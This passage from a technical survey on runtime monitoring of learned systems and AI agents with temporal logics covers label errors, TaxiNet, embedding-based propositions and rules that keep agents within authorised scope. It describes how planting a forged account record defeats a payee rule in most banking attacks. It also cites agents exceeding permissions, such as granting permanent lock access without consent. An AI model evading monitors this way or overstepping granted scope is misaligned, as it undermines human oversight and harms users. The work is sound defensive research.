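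| Judgement by a person or language model | a reader decides whether the customer consented | two readers disagree about the same message |

Logged fields are usually the most reliable source, but a field may record something slightly different from the proposition. For example, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* uses robot recordings that do not state when the arm is holding an object, so it infers this from the gripper reading.

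A text pattern gives the same label to the same text every time, so an engineer can reproduce each mistake and correct the pattern. One such mistake was the keyword that caused chat invitations in the agent logs to be labeled as approvals. A classifier's errors are harder to correct individually and often depend on conditions such as light or weather.

Only a judge can take the full meaning of a message into account, but judges may disagree. Bensalem and colleagues count such disagreement as an error that training cannot remove, because no classifier can agree with both people when they label the same image differently. For consent, there is no true labelling function to estimate until the company defines whether reluctant agreement counts.

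### How label errors pass through a formula

The monitor can miss p, labeling it false when it is true, or falsely detect p, labeling it true when it is false. Let m be the probability of a miss and f the probability of a false detection. Suppose first that errors at different steps are independent.

If p holds at all n steps, the monitor reports "always p" as satisfied only if the network misses p at none of them, which has probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The probability of a false violation report is therefore 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 steps, or ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second, this is about 95%. Reducing it to 5% would require a miss rate of at most about one in 5,850 frames.

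"Eventually p" has the opposite problem, because a single false detection satisfies it. The table gives the probability of a wrong verdict in four cases over 300 steps, with both error rates at 1%.

| What really happens | Wrong verdict | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p holds at every step | "always p" is violated | 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ | 95% |
| p fails at exactly one step | "always p" is satisfied | f(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.05% |
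| p never holds | "eventually p" is satisfied | 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ | 95% |
| p holds at exactly one step | "eventually p" is not satisfied | m(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.05% |

The two values are small because the monitor reports "always p" as violated in nearly every run, including the runs where it is violated, so they don't show that the monitor is good.

Negation swaps the two kinds of error, since a miss of p is a false detection of "not p". False alarms from the rule "never p" therefore occur at the rate of p's false detections, not its misses. Making a pedestrian detector more sensitive reduces false alarms from "a pedestrian is always visible" but increases them from "no pedestrian is ever on the track".

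Operators that refer to the past can preserve an error. In `G(refund → O consented)`, one false detection of consent permits every later refund in the conversation. If the labeller wrongly detects consent in 1% of messages, 26% of 30-message conversations with no real consent will contain at least one false detection.

Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. If p always holds and the misses still average 1% but come in bursts of 30 frames, only about one 300-frame run in ten contains a miss. If the probability of a miss at each step is m, the probability of at least one miss in n steps lies between m and the smaller of nm and 1, depending on how the misses are correlated.

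Correlation between errors reduces false alarms, but it makes real violations easier to overlook. Suppose p is false for ten steps in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of a false detection at all ten steps is 0.01¹⁰, practically zero. If the same cause affects all ten frames, the probability can be as high as 1%.

A monitor's errors are most dangerous when they correlate with those of the system it checks. If a car's controller and its monitor use the same detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake and the monitor does not report a violation of `G(pedestrian → X brake)`. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish model-level propositions, which bound the detector's error over all possible next inputs, from instance-level propositions, which bound its error on the current input. They consider model-level propositions sufficient when perception failures are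 unrelated to other failures, and recommend instance-level ones when a correlation is likely.

### Remedies and what they assume

The monitor can wait until p has been labelled false in three consecutive frames before it reports a violation of "always p". If p is missed independently in 1% of frames, this reduces the probability of a false alarm in 300 frames from 95% to at most 0.03%. The method assumes that real violations last at least three frames. It also assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are independent, and it gives almost no protection against bursts of 30 wrong frames.

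With **three-valued verdicts**, the labeller can output "unknown" when its confidence is low. "Always p" is then violated if any label is false, satisfied if all are true, and unknown otherwise. This helps only if the labeller outputs "unknown" on the inputs it is likely to mislabel. It can also leave most runs undecided. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of being labelled unknown, the verdict is "unknown" for about 95% of 300-frame runs with no frame labelled false.

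Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace the third value with degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. After r observations for p and s against it, the values are

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

where W is often 2. Eight observations for p and none against it give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The temporal operators combine such opinions over time, and thresholds turn the result into a verdict.

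How to combine observations depends on whether they are independent. Adding up the evidence from 100 nearly identical frames gives a belief of 0.98, even if fog caused the same detection error in every frame. For dependent observations, Herd and colleagues suggest operators that average opinions. They leave the choice to the user, who must also decide whether the approach suits the requirement. Accumulating evidence works well for a lasting fact such as "there is an obstacle", but evidence from other frames can outweigh a violation that lasts a single frame.

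**Probabilities over labels.** A monitor can also keep the classifier's probabilities and compute the probability that the whole formula holds. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that when the classifier assigns p a probability of 90%, p is true about 90% of the time. The monitor also needs a model of how the errors depend on one another. If it treats them as independent and p has a probability of 99% in each of 300 frames, the probability of "always p" is only about 5%, which is another form of the original problem.

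**A limit on the number of errors.** *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that the true trace differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values. If the recorded trace is {a}{b}, the propositions are a and b, and k = 1, the true trace could be {a}{b} itself or any of the four traces that differ from it in one value. The method infers LTL formulas from example traces and requires a formula to fit at least one of these candidates for each recorded trace, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. Its formulas were closer to the correct ones than those of a method that treats the recorded traces as correct.

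A monitor could use the same idea and give a verdict only when all candidates agree. It could report a violation of "always p" when more than k labels are false, but it could never confirm "always p", because changing one label to false would violate it. The method also needs a known k, but the number of wrong labels varies between traces. With independent errors at 1%, a 300-step trace contains three wrong labels on average, but sometimes seven or eight.

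**Conformal prediction sets.** Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to calculate how large a classifier's errors tend to be. The classifier then gives a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. For a single proposition, the set {true, false} means "unknown". The examples and the new case must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability, as when all come independently from the same source. Even if each frame's set contains the true label with 99% probability, the probability that all the sets in a 300-frame run do so may be much lower, so it is better to calibrate on whole runs.

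One wrong label can move a reward machine into the wrong state, and all later rewards may then be wrong. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from labels with known uncertainty. It searches for a machine that fits as many of the low-uncertainty histories as possible, using ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from noisy examples. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) reports that agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with hand-made machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent network to remember the past. The method relies on the uncertainty estimates, so a sensor that gives wrong labels with low estimated uncertainty could still cause errors.

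### TaxiNet: a network replaced by its error rates

A wrong label does not always cause a failure, because the system may correct itself at the next step. Estimating how often it does requires analysing the perception network together with the controller and the vehicle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle.

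The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. They divided positions into five classes and headings into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as turned to one side and 148 as turned to the other. In the model, an aircraft heading straight is therefore read as straight with probability 67.5%, as turned to the first side with probability 30.4%, and as turned to the other with probability 2.1%.

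The table and simple models of the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. The model checker PRISM calculated the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. Confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images, were much harder to compute, and the researchers got no further than four steps within a two-hour limit.

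They also tested a guard that rejects an image if the activity inside the network resembles a pattern associated with errors. The system then takes another image. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the accuracy for headings rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated probability of failure also fell. The system gives up after a fixed number of rejected images, which is ten in the published model. If each image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. The rejections would not be independent in fog, however, because it would affect all ten images.

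The analysis assumed that images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters by splitting the images into bright and dark ones and making a separate table for each. TaxiNet's accuracy for headings was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. Of the dark images that showed a centred aircraft heading straight, the network classified 621 as turned to one side and 499 correctly.

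They then calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the line in 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| one table for all images | 30.7% |

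The single table corresponds to lighting that changes randomly from step to step. It overstates the risk in daylight tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half.

The first row also shows how much the controller corrects for wrong heading estimates. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 91.25% would give a 97% chance of at least one wrong estimate in 40 steps, yet the aircraft strays too far in at most 3% of runs. A monitor for "the heading estimate is always correct" would flag nearly every run, although few are dangerous.

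Watson and colleagues prove a general bound for unpredictable sequences of light and dark. Suppose each stretch of 20 steps has a failure probability of at most ε from every starting distribution in some set, and the runs that don't fail end with a distribution in the same set. Then k stretches in any order have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Unlike the similar formula for false alarms, this bound doesn't require independent stretches, because the set includes every distribution that the surviving runs of the previous stretch can end with. Within a stretch, the model still draws each reading afresh, so it does not represent a dirty lens that causes the same error for a minute.

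### Predicates as distances to reference images

TaxiNet estimates two quantities that engineers chose in advance. Embedding Temporal Logic aims to make it easier to add new propositions. It uses a pretrained network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar scenes get similar numbers. An engineer defines a proposition with one or more reference images, and the proposition is true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold. Formulas combine these propositions with "until", "always" and "eventually".

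In one example, the reference images show a robot arm that is not holding the object, and the threshold is 0.409. Four frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The proposition "not grasped" is true in the first three and false in the fourth, where the arm has grasped the object. The distances have no physical unit, so the threshold is meaningful only for this encoder, distance measure and set of reference images.

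*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* gives two ways to set the threshold. The first is to choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score on labelled frames. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected. It equals 1 only if both are perfect.

The second method uses conformal prediction on whole runs. For each of n labelled runs, it takes the largest distance among the frames in which the proposition is really true. Any smaller threshold would miss at least one of these frames. It then sorts the n values and uses the one in place ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest. In a new run, there is then at least a 90% probability that the threshold catches every frame in which the proposition is true. The frames within a run may depend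 on one another in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable, so a new camera or a different room can invalidate the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only misses, so a threshold large enough to make the proposition always true would satisfy it. Whether avoiding misses is cautious depends on the formula. Fewer misses mean fewer undetected violations of "never enter the danger zone", but a large threshold makes the monitor more likely to report success too early for "eventually reach the goal".

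The researchers tested the logic on simulated tasks and on recordings of real robots. The table gives F1 scores with the first kind of threshold.

| Task | Embedding Temporal Logic | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaches a goal | 0.85 | – |
| Simulated car avoids a zone | 0.80 | – |
| Simulated arm stacks blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Simulated arm sorts blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
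| Simulated arm picks and places an object | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Real arm, five recordings | 0.813 | 0.390 |

For the car's goal, the monitor agreed with the true labels in 98.6% of frames. A monitor that always output "not there" would have agreed in about 95%, because the published precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the danger zone, where high recall matters more, it lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.92. The monitor correctly identified the order of two goals in every test run.

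In the last row, the alternative is a judgement by Qwen2-VL-2B, a language model that can read images. It is a small model from 2024, so its low score doesn't show how a current model would do. It scored higher than the embeddings on the longest of the five tasks, which has four phases (0.585 versus 0.531). The true labels for these recordings came from the gripper readings. When such a field exists, using it directly is simpler, and embeddings are more useful for propositions that no field records. Even then, someone has to label example runs for each new proposition to set its threshold.

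### From words to propositions

People usually state requirements in ordinary language, so someone also has to connect their words to the system's propositions. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, divide the translation into three steps. For "Eventually pick up the package from room A", the first step replaces the description of the event with a placeholder, which gives "Eventually prop1". The second translates the sentence into `F prop1`. The third replaces the placeholder with a name that the system knows:

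`F pick_up(package1, roomA)`

The third step, called grounding, connects words to a name such as `pick_up(package1, roomA)`. For a monitor, grounding also includes determining when that proposition is true, and one of the four sources of labels still has to do this.

GinSign performs this step with a small language model that chooses from a list. The model first chooses a predicate such as `pick_up`, which determines the number and types of the arguments, and then chooses each argument from the names of the right type. The list is part of the input, so the same model can work with a different system.

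The group tested GinSign on its own dataset, VLTL-Bench, which contains requirements in English, the correct formulas and example traces for three domains. The traffic-light domain has 4 predicates and 175 possible arguments, search and rescue has 7 and 44, and the warehouse has 5 and 82. The table compares GinSign with Lang2LTL, an earlier system that chooses the name with the most similar embedding. The grounding scores cover whole propositions for Lang2LTL and arguments for GinSign, which chose every predicate correctly.

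| Domain | System | Grounding (F1) | Correct formulas with placeholders | Correct formulas with real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Lang2LTL | 86.2% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Traffic lights | GinSign | 97.9% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | Lang2LTL | 77.6% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Search and rescue | GinSign | 91.1% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | Lang2LTL | 61.8% | 100% | 38.8% |
| Warehouse | GinSign | 94.2% | 100% | 95.0% |

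Both systems got the temporal operators right every time, so all the errors in the last column come from the names. The warehouse is hard for Lang2LTL because the English descriptions often differ from the names in the system, as when "bookbag" stands for `backpack`.

Grounding errors add up within a formula as label errors do along a trace. Lang2LTL's scores in the last column are close to the squares of its grounding scores (74%, 60% and 38%), as one would expect if a typical formula contained two propositions with independent errors. GinSign's scores in that column are higher than this calculation predicts, possibly because F1 gives more weight to rare names than the share of correct formulas does.

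GinSign performs worse on systems it has not seen. When English and colleagues trained it on two domains and tested it on the third, F1 for arguments fell to between 61% and 73%, and F1 for predicates ranged from 51% to 100%. A company's own tools and names would also be new to the model unless the company trained it on its own examples. The method also covers only propositional LTL without time bounds, so it cannot translate the refund rule with its 24-hour limit.

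By definition, GinSign's grounding step assigns one of the system's predicates to every phrase, even if none fits. If the only predicates are the customer-service agent's tools, `lookup`, `approve`, `refund` and `spawn`, then "the customer consented" has to be mapped to one of them, perhaps `approve`. The resulting formula, `G(refund → O approve)`, looks reasonable and is easy to monitor, but it accepts a refund that a manager approved but the customer never agreed to.

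## Whether the difficulty lies in the propositions or the operators

When a translation turns "no refund unless the customer consented" into `G(refund → O approve)`, the operators are right and only the proposition is wrong. Cases like this suggest that richer logics address the wrong problem. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Propositions with memory can replace missing operators.
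2. Most requirements that people write fit a few simple temporal patterns.
3. The words that matter most, such as "harm", "consent" and "authorised scope", have no agreed test on observations.
4. A verdict is no better than its labels.

The conclusion is that the difficulty of grounding propositions, rather than the limited expressive power of the operators, limits how useful temporal requirements are for learned systems. The premises come from different writers, some of whom would reject this conclusion.

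### Propositions with memory

The propositions `even`, `test_mode` and `covered` supported the first premise. In general, a program can read the whole log so far and add `ok` to the label unless the requirement has already been violated. The formula `G ok` then expresses any safety requirement, meaning one whose violations always show within a finite part of the run.

This fails for requirements without a deadline, such as "every opened ticket is eventually closed". No finite part of a run violates this one, so `ok` would always hold. But a different proposition is enough, even if the number of tickets is unlimited. Let `progress` be true at a step if no ticket is open, or if the ticket that has been open longest closes at that step. On infinite traces, and if each ticket opens only once, the requirement is equivalent to `GF progress`:

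- If every ticket eventually closes, then at any moment either no ticket is open or the oldest open one will close later. So `progress` holds again and again.
- If some tickets never close, take the one that opened first. Once all earlier tickets have closed, it remains the oldest open ticket forever, and `progress` never holds again.

The objection that a fixed list of propositions cannot track unboundedly many objects is therefore correct only if each label depends on its own event alone, as assumed in the proof about order numbers in the section on MFOTL. If the program that assigns the labels has memory, it can track the objects and record the result in a proposition, although the formula then no longer identifies the ticket.

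A more serious objection is that the memory is in code that nobody has verified. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a stateful rule can encode a check of the history, given enough custom code, but object that developers then rewrite each policy for each application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse. Suppose a company extends its approval window from 24 to 48 hours. In MFOTL, a number in the formula changes. If the policy is written as `G(refund → covered)`, only the code that computes `covered` changes, so a reviewer who compares the old and new formulas finds no difference. The formula `GF progress` also doesn't indicate that it is about tickets.

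An MFOTL monitor is also code, as a defender of the premise can reply, but developers write it once for all formulas, and VeriMon's correctness proof covers every formula it accepts, whereas the program behind `covered` needs its own proof. The defender's stronger point is that no tool can decide in general whether one MFOTL policy implies another, so the explicit formula's advantage is mainly that people can read it.

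The first premise is true, but the same reasoning would imply that "until" and "once" are useless, since `G ok` also makes them unnecessary for safety requirements. Few people would accept that conclusion. Someone still has to match approvals with refunds, either in the formula or in the labelling program.

### What people write

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) provide evidence for the second premise in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, and sorted them by hand into eight patterns. The systems ranged from hardware protocols to avionics and databases.

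| Pattern | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | q follows every p | 245 | 44% |
| Universality | p always holds | 119 | 21% |
| Absence | p never holds | 85 | 15% |
| Existence | p holds at some point | 26 | 5% |
| Precedence | p only after q | 26 | 5% |
| Response chain | response with sequences of events | 8 | 1% |
| Precedence chain | precedence with sequences of events | 1 | 0.2% |
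| Bounded existence | p holds a limited number of times | 1 | 0.2% |
| None of these | – | 44 | 8% |

Of the specifications, 511 (92%) matched a pattern, and the three most common patterns covered about 80%. Each pattern has a scope, the part of the run in which it must hold, such as the time between two events. About four-fifths of the specifications applied to the whole run, for which the three common patterns are `G(p → F q)`, `G p` and `G ¬p`.

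However, people may write only what their language allows. Everyone in the survey wrote for tools that check finite models, so a requirement about unlimited numbers of objects could enter the sample only in a reduced form. One published entry requires that a server that requests registration eventually be registered:

`G(requested[i] → F registered[i])`

According to a note, this formula "is replicated for all modeled servers". The engineer expressed "for all" by copying the formula for each server, and the survey counts it as an ordinary response property. The totals do not separate such copies from other properties. Dwyer and colleagues also note that response and precedence do not pair each request with its own answer, so we cannot tell from the table how many engineers wanted this pairing.

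The researchers wrote different kinds of specifications once they had a list of patterns with ready-made formulas. They, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, 165 before the list existed and 139 afterwards. The share that applied to only part of the run rose from 5% to 33%, and several complex patterns, such as chains, appeared only in the later group. The earlier specifications may therefore have been simpler partly because complex ones were hard to write. For example, one requirement in the survey paper is that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors. This is a case of bounded existence and takes five nested "untils" in LTL, which may be why that pattern occurs only once in the table.

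A second piece of counterevidence comes from monitoring. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, reports that the specifications her group checks on unmanned aircraft do not follow the earlier patterns. She lists five kinds:

- a sensor's readings stay within its range;
- they change at a plausible rate;
- related sensors agree;
- a command leads to the expected sequence of events;
- all components have the same view of the situation.

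Her system also combines temporal formulas with Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely each fault is. For one magnetometer, six temporal formulas supply the inputs for five possible faults.

Still, the temporal order in these examples is simple. "The altimeter stays in range" is `G p`, and a take-off procedure is a chain. The new elements are arithmetic and probability. Similarly, "a refund needs an earlier approval" is plain precedence, and MFOTL adds the conditions that the approval is recent, applies to the same purchase and covers the amount. The survey therefore supports the second premise for temporal order but provides little evidence about data. Expressive power includes both, so a defender of the argument cannot use the 92% to dismiss quantifiers. A survey from 1999 also cannot show how often agents need rules with an unusual temporal structure, such as permissions that end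 when a subagent returns.

### Words without an agreed test

The third premise has the most supporters. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless requires a full specification of "harm". It adds that "misinformation" may not be easy to define, because even an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

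These examples are difficult for different reasons. People disagree about how to define misinformation. They would probably agree afterwards whether a new virus had harmed anyone, but no measurement at the time of synthesis settles the question. Dickson thinks a precise answer would require simulating the virus in a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same criticism and points out that the function of much human RNA is unknown.

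For approval, the disagreement can be measured. Kekatos and colleagues searched the 483 recorded attacks in STAC for approvals in three ways:

| Test for an approval | Attacks with at least one |
|---|---|
| The name of a tool suggests approval | 6 |
| A user message contains a phrase that grants permission | 39 |
| A user message contains a looser keyword | 70 |

The logs were the same each time, and yet the count varied almost twelvefold.

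Missing definitions are a problem for conventional software too. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* points out that there is no formal specification for the Chrome browser or even the PDF format. The problem is worse for learned systems, because people often use machine learning for functions they cannot program directly. Bensalem and colleagues give the lack of specifications as one reason learned models are unlikely to become as reliable as the best conventional software. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* cites Seshia and colleagues (2018) for the view that writing specifications over learned representations is an open challenge. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, holds that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental as well as practical limits.

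Rozier calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. In a study of air traffic control, preparing the inputs took over 100 hours of human work, while model checking took less than 10 hours of computing. A larger study needed more than 1,000 hours of work for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each. But this bottleneck is broader than grounding. The inputs included models of the system as well as formulas, and she also describes teams that wrote down their requirements too late or mixed several levels of detail in one sentence.

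One objection to the third premise is that many requirements on agents concern logged calls, whose names and arguments are not in dispute. Defenders of formal guarantees choose similarly undisputed examples. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, for example so that they provably do not leak cryptographic keys. Another commenter objects that the proposals Dickson criticises address narrower questions than whether DNA is harmful, such as whether a synthesiser can produce certain pathogens. The talk *Provably Safe AI* uses addition, whose definition everyone agrees on. It describes a trained network from which a program extracted Python code. The researchers then proved that this code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data.

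The testable version of a requirement often differs from the original. A list of pathogens omits undiscovered ones. In the same discussion, a critic imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Its programmer can specify what the program does, but specifying that it breaks nothing elsewhere would require knowledge of every system it might reach. Harm can also be in the text of a message, as in most of R-Judge's unsafe records.

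A company can give the proposition "consent" an exact test by changing its procedure, but it has no comparable way to test for "harm". For consent, the company can add a button to the conversation, tell customers what the button means, and define consent as pressing it. Customers who press the button without reading still count as consenting, so the company has to decide whether that is acceptable.

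### What labels can and cannot determine

If two runs have identical labels throughout, every formula gives them the same verdict, so no operator can recover information that the labels omit. This is a more exact version of the fourth premise, which Rozier puts as "garbage in, garbage out". Taken literally, Rozier's phrase is wrong, because labels that are 99% accurate can give a wrong verdict in 95% of runs, as the error calculation showed, and wrong labels can give the right verdict when their errors cancel out.

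Dickson illustrates such a limit with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even a perfect result would leave the other 80%.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, defends formal guarantees and aims to extend them to the physical world by modeling it formally. Dickson reports that it too mentions the difficulty of measuring the world's initial state well enough, though only in a footnote. Both sides accept that a proof depends on how well the model describes the world, but they disagree about whether the description can ever be good enough.

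Operators can expose bad labels if the log contains overlapping information. In two of Rozier's examples, three altimeters should agree apart from noise, and a sensor is faulty if it shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows. A monitor can check both conditions without knowing the true altitude, but it cannot find an error that all three altimeters share.

### Replacing a vague word by a relation

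Even if all four premises held in some form, the conclusion would not follow, because a richer logic can sometimes make the vague proposition unnecessary. For example, no reliable test exists for "malicious transfer", but a rule that the payee must have appeared in earlier account data needs only recorded facts and a quantifier. This rule nearly halved the false alarms in a small sample of harmless banking runs.

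Changing only the labels helped less. Kekatos and colleagues kept the generic rules fixed and tried four ways of sorting tools into action types. The one that detected the most AgentDojo attacks also flagged the most harmless runs.

A defender of the argument can reply that "unknown payee" does not mean "malicious". The rule flags the first payment to an honest supplier and accepts a payment to a dishonest supplier the company has dealt with before. `known_payee` also needs grounding. The original test accepted any account number that appeared in earlier text in the format of an account record. When the researchers added one such line, containing the attacker's account number, to each of the 403 successful banking attacks that the rule had flagged, the rule no longer fired in 94.0% of them. A similar line stopped the rule about email recipients from firing in 99.0% of 203 attacks. Mentioning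 the account or address in ordinary prose had no effect.

They then repaired the test with another relation. A payee now counts as known only if it appears in the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. With Y for "at the previous step", the rule is in effect

`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O ∃t (result(t, p) ∧ Y lookup(t)))`

None of the planted lines worked against this version, and on the original runs it flagged the same attacks and raised the same false alarms as before. An attacker who can forge a lookup or who controls the tool that answers it could still defeat this version.

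In this case a temporal operator fixed a problem with a proposition, so grounding and expressive power are not independent. Each relation replaces a judgement with smaller facts that also need grounding. This is progress only if those facts are easier to establish than the judgement. For example, it is easier to establish that an account number came from the bank's own records than that a transfer is malicious.

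Even when the propositions and operators are adequate, a check can fail because the rule itself is wrong or missing. In the study of Java rules by Legunsen and colleagues, the propositions were exact program events and the logics could express the rules, but more than four-fifths of the inspected violations were false alarms. Missing rules explain why perfect information about one proposition barely improved ContrAgent's detection of unsafe runs.

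### The agent stays within its authorised scope

In September 2026, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The shortest formula for this requirement is

`G in_scope`

The requirement belongs to the survey's second most common pattern, and LTL is more than sufficient to express it. But a person or another model has to judge every action in light of everything the user has said.

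In MFOTL, one can define the scope by permissions. Let `call(a, r)` mean that the agent performs action a on resource r, and let `grant(u, a, r)` mean that user u permits it. A table of owners is available at every position. The rule is

`G ∀a ∀r (call(a, r) → ∃u (¬revoke(u, a, r) S[0,24] (grant(u, a, r) ∧ owner(u, r))))`

Every call needs a grant that the resource's owner issued within the last 24 hours and has not revoked. Suppose Ann owns the invoices and Cleo owns the salary records.

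| Hour | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | grant(Ann, read, invoices) | – |
| 1 | call(read, invoices) | allowed |
| 2 | call(delete, invoices) | violation: the grant covers only reading |
| 3 | grant(Ben, read, salaries) | – |
| 4 | call(read, salaries) | violation: Ben does not own the records |
| 5 | revoke(Ann, read, invoices) | – |
| 6 | call(read, invoices) | violation: Ann has withdrawn the grant |

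The LTL formula `G(call → O grant)` accepts the whole log. The MFOTL monitor also reports which action and resource lacked permission, information that a false value of `in_scope` does not provide.

The new formula requires fewer judgements. If an agent makes 200 calls under three grants, someone has to interpret three grants instead of 200 actions. With an independent error rate of 1% per judgement, the chance of at least one error falls from 87% to 3%. An error in a grant lasts longer, though, because it affects every call that relies on it, so it makes sense for the owner to confirm the exact permission before the agent starts.

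Several parts of the formula still need grounding:

| Part | What someone must determine | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | which permission a call needs | `run(script)`, where the script deletes files |
| Resource r | whether two names refer to the same thing | a folder and a link to it |
| Grant | what the user's words permit | "Please sort out the invoices" |
| The log | whether it contains every action | a script that opens its own network connection |

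The formula does not include the purpose of an action. An agent with permission to read customer records for refunds could use the records to compile a marketing list, and every call would still have a valid grant. Adding a purpose to each grant and call would help only if the agent stated its purpose truthfully or someone else could determine it.

In one R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues miss this because their keywords for risky actions do not include granting access. A special rule that requires earlier consent for any permanent grant catches it. But the rule's proposition `consent()` has no arguments, so consent for a different visitor or lock would also satisfy the rule.

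### An experiment with separate logic and labels

One could find out how much the propositions and the operators each contribute to the difficulty by checking the same agent runs with every combination of three rule languages and three kinds of label.

| Rule languages | Sources of labels |
|---|---|
| a list of risky actions, with no temporal operators | keywords |
| LTL without data | a language model |
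| MFOTL | human readers |

A separate group of people would read each whole run, without seeing the rules or labels, and decide whether the agent had stayed within its scope. Their decisions would be the standard for counting missed violations and false alarms.

The first premise is a problem for this design because a labeller that may read the whole history can output `in_scope` directly, and then all three languages do equally well. Each label must therefore depend on only a small, fixed part of the log. The current event and the message it answers would be a reasonable limit, since "yes, go ahead" has no meaning without the question before it. For MFOTL, the labeller would also extract values such as the resource and the user who gave permission.

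With human labels, the improvement from LTL to MFOTL measures how much quantifiers and time bounds help. With MFOTL, the improvement from keywords to human labels measures how much better grounding helps. Errors that remain with human labels and MFOTL indicate missing or mistaken rules, or facts that the log does not contain. All nine combinations are necessary because the factors can interact. For example, correctly identifying the owner of each resource does not help if the LTL formula cannot compare owners.

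Two studies have carried out parts of this design. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* compares monitors that use learned propositions with monitors that use the true state, which isolates label errors. Kekatos and colleagues added information to the AgentDojo banking records step by step, first the type of action, then the recipient and the source of the account data. They could not add approvals or times, which these records lack.

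The experiment would therefore need new recordings. These could combine conversations like those in τ-bench, where users can approve actions, with attack labels like AgentDojo's. Some attacks should also target the monitor, since the original and repaired payee rules gave identical results until someone planted a false record. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 25% to within three percentage points would take roughly 800 independent harmless runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

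Two groups of readers should judge a sample of the runs. If they disagree about "authorised scope" in 10% of the runs, no monitor can agree with both groups on more than 90% of the sample, whatever logic or labels it uses.
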